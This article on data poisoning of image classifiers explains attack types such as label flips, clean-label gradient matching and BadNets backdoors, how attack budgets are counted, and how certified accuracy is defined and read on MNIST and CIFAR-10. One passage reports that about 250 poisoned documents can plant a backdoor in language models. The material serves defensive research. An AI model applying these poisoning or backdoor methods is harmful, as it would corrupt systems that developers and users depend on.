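# Data poisoning of image classifiers: threat models and the measurement of certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

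## Poisoned training data and why defences are given proofs

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts, deletes, relabels or otherwise changes some of the training examples, and the trained model makes errors that a model trained on clean data would not have made. The earliest targets were security tools such as worm detectors and spam filters. Much of the later research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Some defences proposed for them come with a proof that the classifier's answer for a given picture stays the same as long as the attacker has changed no more than a stated number of training examples.

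### From labelled examples to predictions

To build an image classifier, a developer collects pictures and labels each one with its class. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its answers on these pictures match the labels as closely as possible. A formula called the loss measures the remaining disagreement. The developer then checks the classifier on a test set, which contains labelled pictures not used in training.

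Research on poisoning often studies support vector machines (SVMs), neural networks and ensembles. Training an SVM finds the boundary that separates two classes of points with the widest possible margin. In the simplest version, the boundary is flat, each picture is a point with one coordinate per pixel, and every point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary adds a penalty to the loss. A neural network passes the pixel values through layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the weights, often millions of them, in small steps that lower the loss. An ensemble is a set of classifiers that all receive the same picture. Under a majority vote, its output is the class with the most votes, even if that is less than half of them.

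A false label contributes to the loss in the same way as a true one, and attackers exploit this. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the effect with a flat boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs. When the attacker adds a few poisoned points in well-chosen places, the boundary that minimises the loss rotates, and genuine stop signs end up on the speed-limit side. The crudest way to make a poisoned point is a label flip, which gives a training picture the wrong label and leaves the picture unchanged. In a clean-label attack, the label remains correct and the attacker makes changes to the picture that are too small for a person to notice.

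Poisoning requires some access to the training data, which is often easy to get. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, observe that an attacker can add poisoned data to a system that trains on user submissions by creating a user account. Developers also scrape pictures from the web, where anyone can post them. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search.

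### Attacks on the training set and attacks on the test image

Poisoning differs from the better-known attack of altering a picture so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls evasion. NIST sorts attacks by when they take place. An evasion attack happens after deployment and changes the input picture but not the classifier's parameters. A poisoning attack happens during training and changes the parameters, so the classifier may later misclassify a picture that nobody has tampered with. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which treats both attacks on the same type of classifier, assumes in the poisoning case that the attacker leaves the test data alone.

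Evasion and poisoning call for different guarantees, and a classifier can have a strong guarantee against one and none against the other. A useful proof against evasion assumes a limit on how far the attacker can move the pixels of one test image, while a useful proof against poisoning assumes a limit on how many training examples the attacker can touch, and sometimes on what the attacker can do to each.

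### Overall error, one chosen image, or a backdoor

Some attackers use poisoned points to raise the classifier's overall error rate until it is no longer worth using, which Steinhardt and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack. NIST notes that simple label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the training data. Ordinary monitoring of accuracy will usually reveal the damage, though perhaps only once the classifier is in use.

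An attacker who wants to change the classification of only one picture can be much harder to detect. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical security system that classifies images of luggage, and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The attacker can slightly modify a small part of the training set. A human inspector looks at every training picture, finds nothing odd, and confirms the labels. The trained system does well on its validation data and behaves normally until it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

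The attack by Geiping and colleagues works on the gradient, which sets the direction in which a training step moves the network's weights. Training on the target picture with the wrong label would push the weights towards the desired mistake, but the attacker may not add that picture under the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do and know. The attacker instead takes an already trained network and adjusts the pixels of the poisoned pictures, which keep their correct labels, until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled target's gradient. Geiping and colleagues tested this on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They could make a network misclassify a chosen picture by altering 0.1% of the training pictures, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

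A backdoor attack lets the attacker choose the victim image after poisoning the training data. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST credits as the first backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed their labels to a class they had chosen. The trained network associated the patch with that class, so it assigned images with the patch to the class regardless of what else they showed. It classified images without the patch as usual. Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's taxonomy that require some control over both the training data and the test image.

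How useful a guarantee is depends on the attacker's aim. A proof that the prediction on a particular image cannot change directly protects against the luggage attack. Repeating the proof across a test set also limits how far an attacker can raise the error on that set. This kind of proof protects less well against a backdoor, because a proof about a clean image does not carry over to the same image with a trigger pasted on.

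### The datasets

Most of the figures for certified defences come from small, old benchmarks. MNIST contains handwritten digits from forms that US Census Bureau employees and high-school students filled in. MNIST 1/7 keeps only the 1s and 7s, which even a simple classifier can tell apart almost perfectly. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky, who helped make the dataset, reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the training set has exactly 5,000 pictures of each.

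| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| MNIST 1/7 | 2 digits | 13,007 | 2,163 | 28 × 28, greyscale |

CIFAR-10 is the hardest of these. Its backgrounds, poses and colours vary from photograph to photograph. The early neural networks that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline misclassified 18% of the test pictures, or 11% when transformed copies of the training pictures were added to the training set. Error rates below 1% were routine on MNIST by then.

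### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov began the work on MNIST in 2012 with *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They wrote that researchers had until then studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. For each of three pairs of digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), they trained an SVM on 100 randomly drawn images.

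The attack adds one picture. It starts from a copy of, say, a 7 with the label "1" and then changes the pixels so as to do as much harm as possible. In symbols, the attacker chooses the added picture *x* to maximise

L(*x*) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ *f*ₓ(*x*ₖ)),

where the sum runs over 500 validation pictures *x*ₖ with true labels *y*ₖ = ±1, and *f*ₓ is the output of the SVM trained with *x* in its training set. Each term is zero when the SVM puts a validation picture on the correct side with room to spare, and grows as the picture slides towards the wrong side and past it.

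This is hard because *f*ₓ depends on *x* through the whole of training. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that the solution of the SVM's training problem shifts smoothly when one training point moves a little, as long as the same points still determine the boundary. That let them calculate the direction in which to change the pixels. Their procedure takes a small step in that direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising. The foot of the 7 visibly straightens until it resembles a 1, and the lower part of the 9 rounds out like an 8.

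In the example runs, this one picture raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run starts from a plain label flip, so the experiment also shows that a carefully designed point does far more damage than a randomly chosen flip. Adding more such points raised the error further, though results varied a lot between runs.

With 100 training pictures, one extra picture is about 1% of the data, but in the full MNIST 1/7 task it would be less than 0.01%. The attacker also knows the entire training set and can choose the added picture's label. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the entire training set is generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption as a worst-case analysis. An attacker without the real training set could draw a substitute from the same source.

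### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

For a given test image and training method, a defender would like to know *m*, the smallest number of poisoned points that can change the classifier's prediction. A successful attack with 40 points shows that *m* is at most 40, but a better attack might need only five.

A failed attack with 40 poisoned points rules out only that particular choice of points, and there are far too many choices to try. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to relabel exactly ten of the 60,000 MNIST training images, even if the attacker edits no pixels. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore hold that a defence's success against known attacks cannot justify concluding that it will withstand a new one.

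Several published defences against poisoning have been broken. Some defences delete outliers, training points that lie unusually far from the rest, before training starts. Cinà and colleagues describe how Koh and others defeated this common approach by placing several poisoned points close together, so that none of them stood out. Their survey also lists attacks that broke published defences against backdoors, each designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST warns more generally that many machine learning defences were adopted because they appeared to work in practice, and that a new discovery may defeat them.

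A proof gives a lower bound on *m*, the smallest number of poisoned points that can change the prediction. Suppose someone proves that no set of 12 or fewer poisoned points can change it. Then *m* is at least 13, and no later attack can lower that bound. The certified radius of that image is 12. Since an attack with 40 points succeeded, *m* is between 13 and 40, and better proofs or better attacks can narrow the range.

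Computing *m* exactly is usually infeasible. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an apparently simple case, label flips against classifiers with a flat boundary. They showed that even deciding whether *m* is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They therefore compute lower and upper bounds on *m*. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, compute the minimum number of flips for each part separately, and add the results. The sum cannot exceed *m*, because any set of flips that works for the whole training set must include enough flips to work for each part. A separate procedure gives the upper bound.

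On a different collection of handwritten digits, their tool found a test image of a 0 that is easy to attack. Changing two of the thousands of training labels from "0" to "4" is enough for some flat boundary to fit the altered labels and classify the image as a 4. Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the training algorithm and count every flat boundary as a possible outcome, so a given developer's algorithm might not arrive at this one.

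Attacks and certificates swap which bound they provide when the quantity is damage instead of robustness. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the worst-case loss of a poisoned classifier. An actual attack gives a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as anything already achieved, and the certificate gives an approximate upper bound.

A proof covers only the attacks in its threat model, so a proof against label flips gives no guarantee when the attacker also edits the images. A certified radius of 12 does not imply that an attack with 13 poisoned points would succeed, because the method of proof may be too weak to certify a larger radius. A classifier with a small certified radius could therefore be very hard to poison. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is likewise a lower bound on the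 accuracy after any permitted attack of that size, and the true accuracy may be well above it.

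## What it means to bound an attack by a number of training points

A certified radius of 12 means little without a unit, because adding 12 images, deleting 12 and changing the pixels of 12 are different attacks. Researchers working on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have used several units, and the size of the same attack can depend on which one is used.

### The training sets an attacker can reach

A threat model specifies which training sets the attacker could produce from the clean one. Write *D* for the clean set, *P*ᵣ(*D*) for the collection of all sets within reach of a budget *r*, and *f*(*D*, *x*) for the predicted class of a test image *x* after training on *D*. A certificate for *x* is a proof that

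*f*(*D*′, *x*) = *f*(*D*, *x*) for every *D*′ in *P*ᵣ(*D*).

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the certified radius as the largest *r* for which this holds. Researchers can often prove this only for a smaller *r*, and papers then report that value.

A certificate that holds for one set of possible attacks also holds for any subset of it. A certificate against an attacker who can insert, delete and alter images therefore covers an attacker who can only insert them, but not the other way round.

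*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five collections. In each, the attacker may also put the training examples in any order.

- **Adding:** *D*′ contains all of *D* and at most *r* further examples.
- **Removing:** *D*′ is *D* with at most *r* examples missing.
- **Flipping labels:** *D*′ has the same images as *D*, and at most *r* of them have a different label.
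- **Replacing:** *D*′ is the same size as *D*, and at most *r* examples differ.
- **Adding or removing:** *D*′ lacks at most *r* examples of *D* and has at most *r* examples that are not in *D*.

The last collection is larger than its name suggests, because the attacker may remove *r* examples and also add *r*. Replacing an image is the same as modifying it, because the definition doesn't require a modified image to resemble the original.

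### Two ways to count the same attack

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean training set *T* and the poisoned training set *U*:

|*T* ⊖ *U*| = |*T* \ *U*| + |*U* \ *T*| ≤ *r*.

Here *T* \ *U* contains the examples the attacker removed, and *U* \ *T* contains those the attacker inserted. An insertion or a deletion counts as one. A modification counts as two, because it deletes the old version of the example and inserts a new one. A label flip also counts as two, since an example consists of an image and its label.

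This count suits the defence, which splits the training set into separate parts and trains one base model on each. Inserting or deleting an image changes one part, but modifying an image can move it from one part to another, which changes both.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a different formula:

max(|*D*|, |*D*′|) − |*D* ∩ *D*′| ≤ *r*.

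Subtracting the examples that the two sets share leaves the number of examples removed or the number added, whichever is larger. If the attacker removes *a* examples and adds *b*, the symmetric difference is *a* + *b*, and Jia's count is max(*a*, *b*). Under Jia's count, deletions are paired with insertions where possible, and each pair counts as one modification. This count describes exactly the "adding or removing" collection of Gao and colleagues.

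For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the two counts compare as follows.

| Attack | Taken out | Put in | Images afterwards | Symmetric difference | Count of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 10 images | 0 | 10 | 60,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete 10 images | 10 | 0 | 59,990 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace 10 images | 10 | 10 | 60,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Flip 10 labels | 10 | 10 | 60,000 | 20 | 10 |
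| Insert 6 images and delete 4 others | 4 | 6 | 60,002 | 10 | 6 |

The symmetric difference is at least Jia's count and at most twice that count. A radius of *r* in Jia's count therefore covers every attack with a symmetric difference of up to *r*. Conversely, a radius of *r* in symmetric difference guarantees only a radius of *r*/2, rounded down, in Jia's count.

With 1,200 base models on MNIST, Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of 448, the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. This radius covers any combination of insertions and deletions totaling 448, or 0.75% of the training set. It covers only 224 modifications, or 0.37% of the training set, because each modification counts as one deletion and one insertion.

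The conversion matters when comparing two papers' results. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST for 100 poisoned points, which may all be modifications. The comparable results for Levine and Feizi's defence are those at a symmetric difference of 200. Comparing both defences at 100 is fair only if the attacker only inserts points or only deletes them.

Mixed attacks need a formula that charges for each kind of change. For a defence that splits the data much as Levine and Feizi's does, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use

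*r* = *r*_ins + *r*_del + 2*r*_mod,

where the three terms count insertions, deletions and modifications. A budget of 448 would pay for 200 insertions, 48 deletions and 100 modifications.

A label flip can sometimes be counted as one change instead of two. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part of the training set by summing its pixel values, which do not depend on the label. A flipped example therefore stays in its part and affects only one base model. They point this out for a variant of their defence designed against label flips, but the reasoning also applies to the general version with the same assignment rule. At a radius of 448, their general theorem guarantees robustness to 224 flips, and this observation raises the number to 448.

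### Attackers with fewer options

Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish six poisoning models by the changes they allow. Each model allows at most *r* changes in total and, for a clean training set of *n* examples, fixes the range of sizes the poisoned set can have.

| Permitted changes | Size of the poisoned set |
|---|---|
| Insert | *n* to *n* + *r* |
| Delete | *n* − *r* to *n* |
| Modify | *n* |
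| Insert and modify | *n* to *n* + *r* |
| Delete and modify | *n* − *r* to *n* |
| Insert, delete and modify | *n* − *r* to *n* + *r* |

Allowing insertion and deletion but not modification would make a seventh model. Chen and colleagues leave it out because deleting *k* examples and inserting *k* new ones has the same effect as modifying *k*. If each insertion and each deletion counts as one change, however, those *k* modifications count as 2*k* changes, and the seventh model is the symmetric-difference budget of Levine and Feizi.

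If the attacker is known to have fewer options, the certified radius can be larger for the same classifier, because there are fewer poisoned training sets to rule out. Jia and colleagues computed separate certificates for attackers who only insert, only delete or only modify training images. Certified accuracy was highest against deletion, which only reduces the amount of clean data. Certified accuracy against modification alone was the same as against all three changes together, so assuming that the attacker only modifies images does not improve the certificate for their method.

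If the attack budget covers only label flips, the attacker cannot change the images, so every base model can safely learn from all of them as long as it uses only its own share of the labels. With this kind of training, Levine and Feizi's median certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 392 label flips. Against insertions and deletions, where the defender cannot trust the images either, it was nine. Most of that gap reflects whether the defender can trust the images, so the two figures should not appear in one ranking of defences.

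Sometimes the defender knows that part of the data is clean, perhaps because someone has checked it. Chen and colleagues consider one attacker who can tamper with only some of the examples and another who can tamper with only certain classes, such as the 8s and 9s. The defender can then give the clean examples to every base model and take precautions only with the rest. The resulting radius counts only changes to the suspect part, and it no longer holds if an attacker tampers with the part assumed to be clean.

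### Limits on how much each image may change

The budgets above let an attacker turn a modified image into anything at all. Many actual attacks are subtler. The luggage-style attack of Geiping and colleagues, for instance, kept every pixel close to its original value. A threat model can include such a limit. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, let the attacker choose up to *r* training examples and change each image *x* to *x̃* and each label *y* to *ỹ*, subject to

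‖*x* − *x̃*‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖*y* − *ỹ*‖_q ≤ ν.

The subscripts *p* and *q* specify how to measure distance. With *p* = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and with *p* = 2, it is the straight-line distance when each pixel is treated as a coordinate. Setting ν = 0 leaves the labels unchanged, which gives a clean-label attack.

A budget ε on the size of the changes can cover an attacker who slightly changes every training image. A budget on the number of changed images cannot, because the attacker has changed all of them. But a certificate with small ε does not protect against one completely new image, so neither kind of budget replaces the other.

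Other researchers limit the total change to the whole training set. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Weber and colleagues that measures this change by adding up the squared changes to all pixels of all training images and taking the square root. On MNIST 1/7, the largest radius reported for it was 2 pixels. If turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, an attacker reaches this limit by doing so to four pixels in a training set of more than ten million. Spread evenly over the 13,007 images, the same limit allows each image to change by a distance of less than 0.02.

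A certificate can also count altered values instead of altered images. Jia and colleagues compared their method with one by Wang and others that certifies against changes to up to *F* pixel values and labels. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and one label, so they converted the result to ⌊*F*/785⌋ whole examples. This conversion is correct for an attacker who can rewrite an example completely, but it understates the older method's guarantee against attackers who change only part of each example. A certificate for 784 changed values converts to zero examples, although it covers 784 label flips.

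### What the attacker knows

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the clean training data and the defender's algorithm. They concede that this may seem generous, but defend it by citing a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the necessary details. Sosnin and colleagues also give the attacker the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training settings.

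For a certificate, these assumptions cost nothing extra. The proof has to hold for every training set in *P*ᵣ(*D*), including the one that an ignorant attacker would hit upon by sheer luck. Extra knowledge helps an attacker find the most damaging set, but it does not add any sets to the collection. The same applies to knowledge of the test image, which in this kind of proof the attacker may choose before poisoning the data. (Whether the attacker can spend the budget anew on each test image matters only for figures about a whole test set.)

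Randomness complicates this because neural-network training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different classifiers. Gao and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the outcome of these random choices from a weaker one who must poison the data before the learner makes them. A learner may do well on average against the weaker attacker even if, for each outcome, some poisoned set would have fooled it. Their positive result shows that learning is possible against the weaker attacker, but it does not certify individual predictions.

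Many certified defences avoid the problem by making training repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The attacker may know the seed. Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that a certificate for a fixed prediction makes sense only if training is reproducible, since otherwise the prediction might change between runs without an attack. Sosnin and colleagues fix the order of the data, the starting weights and the training settings, and note that their certificates are valid only under these conditions. A developer who retrains from different starting weights would need to compute new certificates.

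Certificates based on voting also assume a very powerful attacker. In the same 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker who changes anything in a base model's training data completely controls that model's vote. Changing one image will rarely have that effect. The assumption lets the proof work for any network architecture, but it makes the certified radii conservative.

### When insertion is the realistic attack

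Steinhardt and colleagues allow the attacker to add points but not to modify existing ones. They observe that many systems constantly collect new data, such as product reviews, feedback on social media or insurance claims. Changing records a company already holds would require breaking into its systems. This argument seems right for a classifier trained on user uploads, and the relevant number in that case is the 448 in the MNIST example.

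It is weaker for data from the web, where an attacker may be able to alter a picture before the developer downloads it. The developer never sees the original, but compared with the training set that would have existed without the attack, one example is missing and another has been added in its place. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) defines the clean set this way, as the data that would have been collected without an attacker. It mentions an attacker who blocks someone's upload and submits it again later. For this kind of attacker, 224 is the safer reading.

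A label-flip budget suits hired labellers, provided that they cannot edit the images. Deletion alone is perhaps the least tempting attack, but Sosnin and colleagues note that it is also worth studying because people may have a legal right to have their data removed. A deletion certificate shows which predictions would stay the same if up to *r* examples were removed.

### A number or a fraction

Steinhardt and colleagues express the budget as a fraction ε of the clean data. The attacker adds ε*n* poisoned points to *n* clean ones, and the defender trains on both. On MNIST 1/7, ε = 0.03 means 390 added points and ε = 0.3 means 3,902. The poisoned share of the combined training set is ε/(1 + ε), or about 23% when ε = 0.3.

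When results on different datasets are compared, how strong they look can depend on whether the radius is given as a number of training points or as a fraction, and on the fraction's denominator. Levine and Feizi's median radius on CIFAR-10 is nine, or 0.018% of the training set. On a German traffic sign dataset with 39,209 training images, their median radius is 20, or 0.05%. But the traffic signs come in 43 classes that average fewer than 1,000 images each, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. As a percentage of the average class size, the radius is about 2.2% for traffic signs and 0.18% for CIFAR-10, a twelvefold difference.

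Theory gives some guidance on whether to measure an attack by the number or the share of poisoned training points as datasets grow. Gao and colleagues study an attacker who knows the test image and can replace *b* of the *m* training examples. They prove that if an arbitrarily low error rate is achievable with enough data and no attacker, it remains achievable under this attack, with certificates, as long as *b* grows more slowly than *m*. A budget equal to the square root of *m* meets this condition and allows about 245 poisoned points among 60,000 and 2,449 among six million, so the number rises while the share falls from 0.4% to 0.04%.

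If the attacker controls a constant fraction of the data, no such general guarantee exists. Gao and colleagues show this for classifiers with a flat boundary through the origin, where the attacker can potentially raise the expected error rate to 100%. Their result concerns the worst possible distribution of data, so it does not rule out a classifier that tolerates a constant fraction of poisoned data on some easy task.

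*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate for a given test image. If even the most data-efficient learner needs at least *n* clean examples to classify the image accurately, the conjectured limit is *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. For an MNIST digit that required 100 clean examples, the limit would be roughly 600 of the 60,000 training examples. Doubling the training set would double this number, but the tolerable fraction would stay near 1/*n*, which depends on how hard the image is to learn. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Gao and colleagues, because *n* can be so large for some tasks that no single fraction is safe for all of them.

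Recent evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples measures an attacker's effort better than their share of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

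Wang and Feizi object to both measures. Someone who can post one poisoned picture online can usually post a thousand, and one attacker can pose as many users, so in practice the developer may have no reliable limit on the number of either. They propose limiting the attack in time instead. Each training example carries the date it became available, and the attacker cannot backdate examples. The earliness of an attack is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If a developer collects data for twelve months and the attacker is active from the third month through the fifth, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three, regardless of how many examples the attacker inserts.

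One test of the idea used news headlines, sorted by month of publication, and a classifier that takes a vote among base models trained on different periods. An attack confined to a few months affects only the base models that use data from those months. The guarantee depends on the dates being accurate and the attack being short, since an attacker who starts early enough and keeps going can affect every model in the vote.

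## Certified accuracy: its definition and how to read the curve

A certified defence computes a radius for each test image, so a run on MNIST or CIFAR-10 yields 10,000 radii. Researchers summarise these as certified accuracy, which they usually plot as a curve against the size of the attack.

### The formula on ten images

Take *N* test images *x*₁, …, *x*_N with true labels *y*₁, …, *y*_N, and let *r*ᵢ be the certified radius of *x*ᵢ. Certified accuracy at *r* is

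CA(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*D*, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ ≥ *r*],

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Jia and colleagues use this formula in their paper on bagging, and Levine and Feizi define the measure the same way in words.

Here are ten invented test images.

| Image | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 14 |
| B | right | 12 |
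| C | right | 9 |
| D | right | 9 |
| E | right | 6 |
| F | right | 4 |
| G | right | 2 |
| H | right | 0 |
| I | wrong | 7 |
| J | wrong | 1 |

Counting the right predictions with a large enough radius gives the whole curve.

| Attack size *r* | Images that count | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A to H | 80% |
| 1–2 | A to G | 70% |
| 3–4 | A to F | 60% |
| 5–6 | A to E | 50% |
| 7–9 | A to D | 40% |
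| 10–12 | A, B | 20% |
| 13–14 | A | 10% |
| 15 or more | none | 0% |

Image I has a radius of 7 but never counts toward certified accuracy, because its prediction is wrong. Its certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that seven poisoned points cannot change that wrong prediction. Rosenfeld (2020) stresses in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that this kind of certificate guarantees an unchanged prediction, not a correct one.

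Clean accuracy is the value at *r* = 0, here 80%, because every radius is at least zero. Defences that can abstain are an exception. The bagging defence of Jia and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close, and the formula counts an abstention as an error, so CA(0) can be lower than the accuracy of the same ensemble if it always had to make a prediction. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) avoid this with a classifier that always makes a prediction and gives doubtful cases a radius of zero.

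The median certified radius, the largest *r* at which certified accuracy is at least 50%, is 6 in the example. It is lower than the ordinary median of the ten radii (6.5) and the median among the eight correct predictions (7.5) because every misclassified image counts as a failure at all attack sizes. A classifier with a clean accuracy below 50% has no median certified radius. Levine and Feizi report "N/A" for a CIFAR-10 ensemble of 1,000 base models that classified 44.52% of the clean test images correctly.

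Papers also define a certificate differently, which can shift the reported number by one. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) guarantees the prediction for attacks strictly smaller than its certificate, so a certificate of 13 in that paper is a certified radius of 12. This difference matters much more at a radius of nine than at 448.

### Why the curve only falls, and why the truth lies above it

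An image with a radius of at least 5 also has a radius of at least 4, so every image that counts at *r* = 5 also counts at *r* = 4. The curve is therefore a step function that never rises as *r* grows. With 10,000 test images, the smallest possible step is 0.01 percentage points, which is why published curves look smooth.

What a developer would really like to know is the accuracy that remains after the most damaging attack within the budget:

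WA(*r*) = min over *D*′ in *P*ᵣ(*D*) of (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*D*′, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ].

Certified accuracy cannot exceed this worst-case accuracy. Every image that counts towards CA(*r*) keeps its correct prediction no matter which poisoned set *D*′ within the budget the developer trains on. The accuracy after any such attack, including the worst one, is therefore at least CA(*r*).

Most papers on these datasets use "certified accuracy" to mean the count of certified images. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the term for the worst-case accuracy itself and treats the count as a lower bound on that accuracy.

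Part of the gap between the two quantities comes from proof methods that fail to certify some robust predictions. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) acknowledge this limitation of their tool in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*.

Attacks can show how far the certified lower bound might be from the true accuracy under poisoning. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own defence and found that the resulting upper bound tracked their certified lower bound reasonably well. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gets both bounds from one calculation. It writes the training process and the number of test errors as a single optimisation problem, in which the attacker picks the poisoned data that cause the most errors. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack. As it searches, the solver also maintains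 an upper limit on the number of errors any attack could cause, and that limit is a valid certificate. If the best attack found reaches the limit, the worst case is known exactly.

### A separate budget for every test image

The other part of the gap arises because certified accuracy assumes that the attacker may spend the budget separately on each test image, as Levine and Feizi state. At *r* = 5, three correct predictions in the example, F, G and H, lack a large enough radius. Suppose that their radii are exact, so that five well-chosen poisoned points can overturn any one of them. The formula then excludes all three, although the attacker may need a different poisoned training set for each.

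A developer who trains once faces only one poisoned training set, so the same five points would have to defeat F, G and H together. The 50% figure is pessimistic in that case.

Whether the pessimism is a fault depends on who needs the guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider loan and parole decisions, where each person wants to know that nobody tampered with the data to force their outcome. A guarantee that covers most people doesn't help someone who might be among the rest. Guarantees for individual images also matter when an attacker wants to get a single bag past a luggage scanner. But against an attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy, a shared budget is the right assumption, and counting images one at a time can badly understate the classifier's robustness. Jia, Liu and colleagues describe a case with two images where the attacker can cause either one to be misclassified but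 not both. The usual count gives a certified accuracy of zero, although accuracy after any single attack is at least one half.

### Certifying many predictions together

Collective certification bounds the number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Jia, Liu and colleagues shows how such a bound can work. It classifies a test image by finding all training images within a fixed distance and counting each one's label as a vote.

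Suppose that this classifier labels one test image "3" and another "8", each with a lead of 160 votes over the runner-up, and that the attacker may replace 100 training images. The proof conservatively assumes that all 100 new images vote for the runner-up in both cases, which cuts each lead to 60. To close both leads, the attacker must also remove 60 neighbours labelled "3" from the first vote and 60 labelled "8" from the second. No training image has both labels, so this takes 120 removals, more than the 100 allowed. At least one of the two predictions must therefore survive, even though neither has a certified radius of 100 on its own.

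The method sorts the test set into groups whose images have different predicted labels, computes the worst case for each group and adds up the results. Jia and colleagues report that joint certification improved this classifier's certified accuracy by 15.1% on MNIST with 1,000 poisoned points.

Chen and colleagues developed a collective certificate for ensembles in their 2022 paper. The attacker chooses which base models to corrupt, up to the budget, and fully controls their votes. These same corrupted models vote on every test image. An optimisation program finds the choice of models that overturns the most correct predictions. The certified count is the number of correct predictions minus the number overturned in this worst case.

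This problem is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues also divide the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add the worst cases. The sum is still a safe bound, though a looser one in principle, because the attacker gets a full budget for every group. With one image per group, it equals the ordinary per-image count. In practice, grouping did better on CIFAR-10 than trying to solve the whole test set at once, because the solver had only about two seconds per image and could not finish the larger problem. The following results are for an ensemble of 50 base models and are counts out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each modification counts as two changes toward the budget.

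| Budget | Certified one by one | Whole test set at once | In groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 |
| 10 | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 |

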